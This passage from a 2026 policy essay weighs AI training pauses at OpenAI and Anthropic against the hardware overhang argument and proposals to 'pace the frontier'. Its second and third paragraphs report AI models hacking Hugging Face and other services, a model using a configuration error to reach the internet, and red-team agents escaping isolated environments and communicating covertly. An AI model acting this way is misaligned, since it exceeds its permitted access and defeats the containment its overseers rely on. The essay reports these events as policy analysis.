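| Anthropic | November until at least January | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research continued |

OpenAI's August pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. After the break-in, OpenAI immediately stopped some work in which its frontier models could run code. It later said meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models were aligned before it began its largest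 training run.

The next pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown ways to do so. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents had moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI repaired the faults and restarted training. One of the faults was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the pause also had some benefit outside the company.

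Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. The delay didn't follow an incident. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, that more than 100 other employees are following, and that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei accepted that continuing smaller experiments would make up for some, but not all, of the lost time.

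Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that new models went on sale as usual, including two on 9 November. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. If so, Anthropic used its chips as much as ever and hardly paused.

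There is no sign yet of a sudden catch-up at OpenAI, and Anthropic's delay isn't over. But even a perfect catch-up would be very hard to see. At OpenAI's estimated rate of growth, a company's computing power increases by about 2% in 11 days, 3% in two weeks and 10% in six weeks. Nobody could distinguish a 3% jump from the ordinary differences between one model and the next. By contrast, the three-year limit on large training runs considered earlier would leave an 18-fold backlog.

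The pauses were also too narrow to test the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some kinds of training, at different times, while their competitors continued. A company that falls a few weeks behind can learn from what its rivals publish or hire their staff, which it couldn't do if everyone had stopped. Data centre construction also continued, so the pauses don't show whether a longer one would reduce orders for chips.

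Heninger thought a ban would dispel the excitement that brings money and talent into AI. Anthropic's share sale offers a little evidence on how investors react to a delay. On 26 October, the company disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month, and investors still bought $81.3 billion of its shares. So a company can delay a model and keep raising money that it could spend on hardware, as people who worry about overhang would expect. But those investors knew the delay would probably be short, and they might react very differently to a law that stopped training for five years.

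### Slowing down while the hardware grows

By late 2026 the heads of the leading companies were arguing for something between a pause and full speed. In July an open letter called on developers and governments to prepare to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow development of the most capable models if necessary. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes the debate that followed over when a slowdown would be prudent and whether to prepare for one. Many people became more alarmed as details of the Hugging Face attack came out.

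Amodei took up the phrase in September. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well, and he doesn't cite the danger of hardware piling up. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes today's models are an almost endless source of insight, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

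Amodei shares one premise with the overhang argument, that the most useful safety work needs models close to the dangerous ones. In 2023 this was a reason to hurry, because such models didn't exist yet. If they exist now, the same premise favours slowing down, since each extra month gives researchers more time to study them. Someone who accepted the overhang argument in 2023 can therefore support pacing in 2026 without changing their mind about overhang.

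What happens to hardware during a slowdown might still be a worry, and proposals for slowing AI development differ a good deal on this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and suggests legal speed limits instead. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with exceptions for safety and security work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work.

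The waiting period slows research by AI but doesn't limit how many chips a company can buy. At its estimated rate of growth, OpenAI's computing power would increase by about 21% in 90 days. The company can use up that small overhang before the next wait begins. Because the waits are short and come with every model, the overhang never gets as large as it would in one long freeze. This is probably the best answer to the overhang argument among the current proposals, though it depends on new models arriving far enough apart that the waits don't overlap.

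Amodei argues for keeping American export controls to limit China's computing power, while cooperating with China on safety. He says he is concerned that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The controls may leave China with less hardware to use in a sudden advance, but they don't limit how much hardware accumulates in the United States.

Musk, who supported Amodei's call, doubted that research would slow. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he suggested companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Companies would then keep using their computing power, so there would be no training overhang, but the gap between the capabilities they have and those the public has seen would grow. Anthropic has already withheld one model, Mythos, from February to June 2026.

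Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Amodei's November essay within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans. Their idea could create a larger overhang than any of the others. If the limit stays fixed for years while companies keep building data centres, the hardware for a much more powerful system will already exist when somebody breaks the rule. Raising the limit gradually would reduce that danger. So would capping hardware growth as well, though OpenAI would find that harder to accept.
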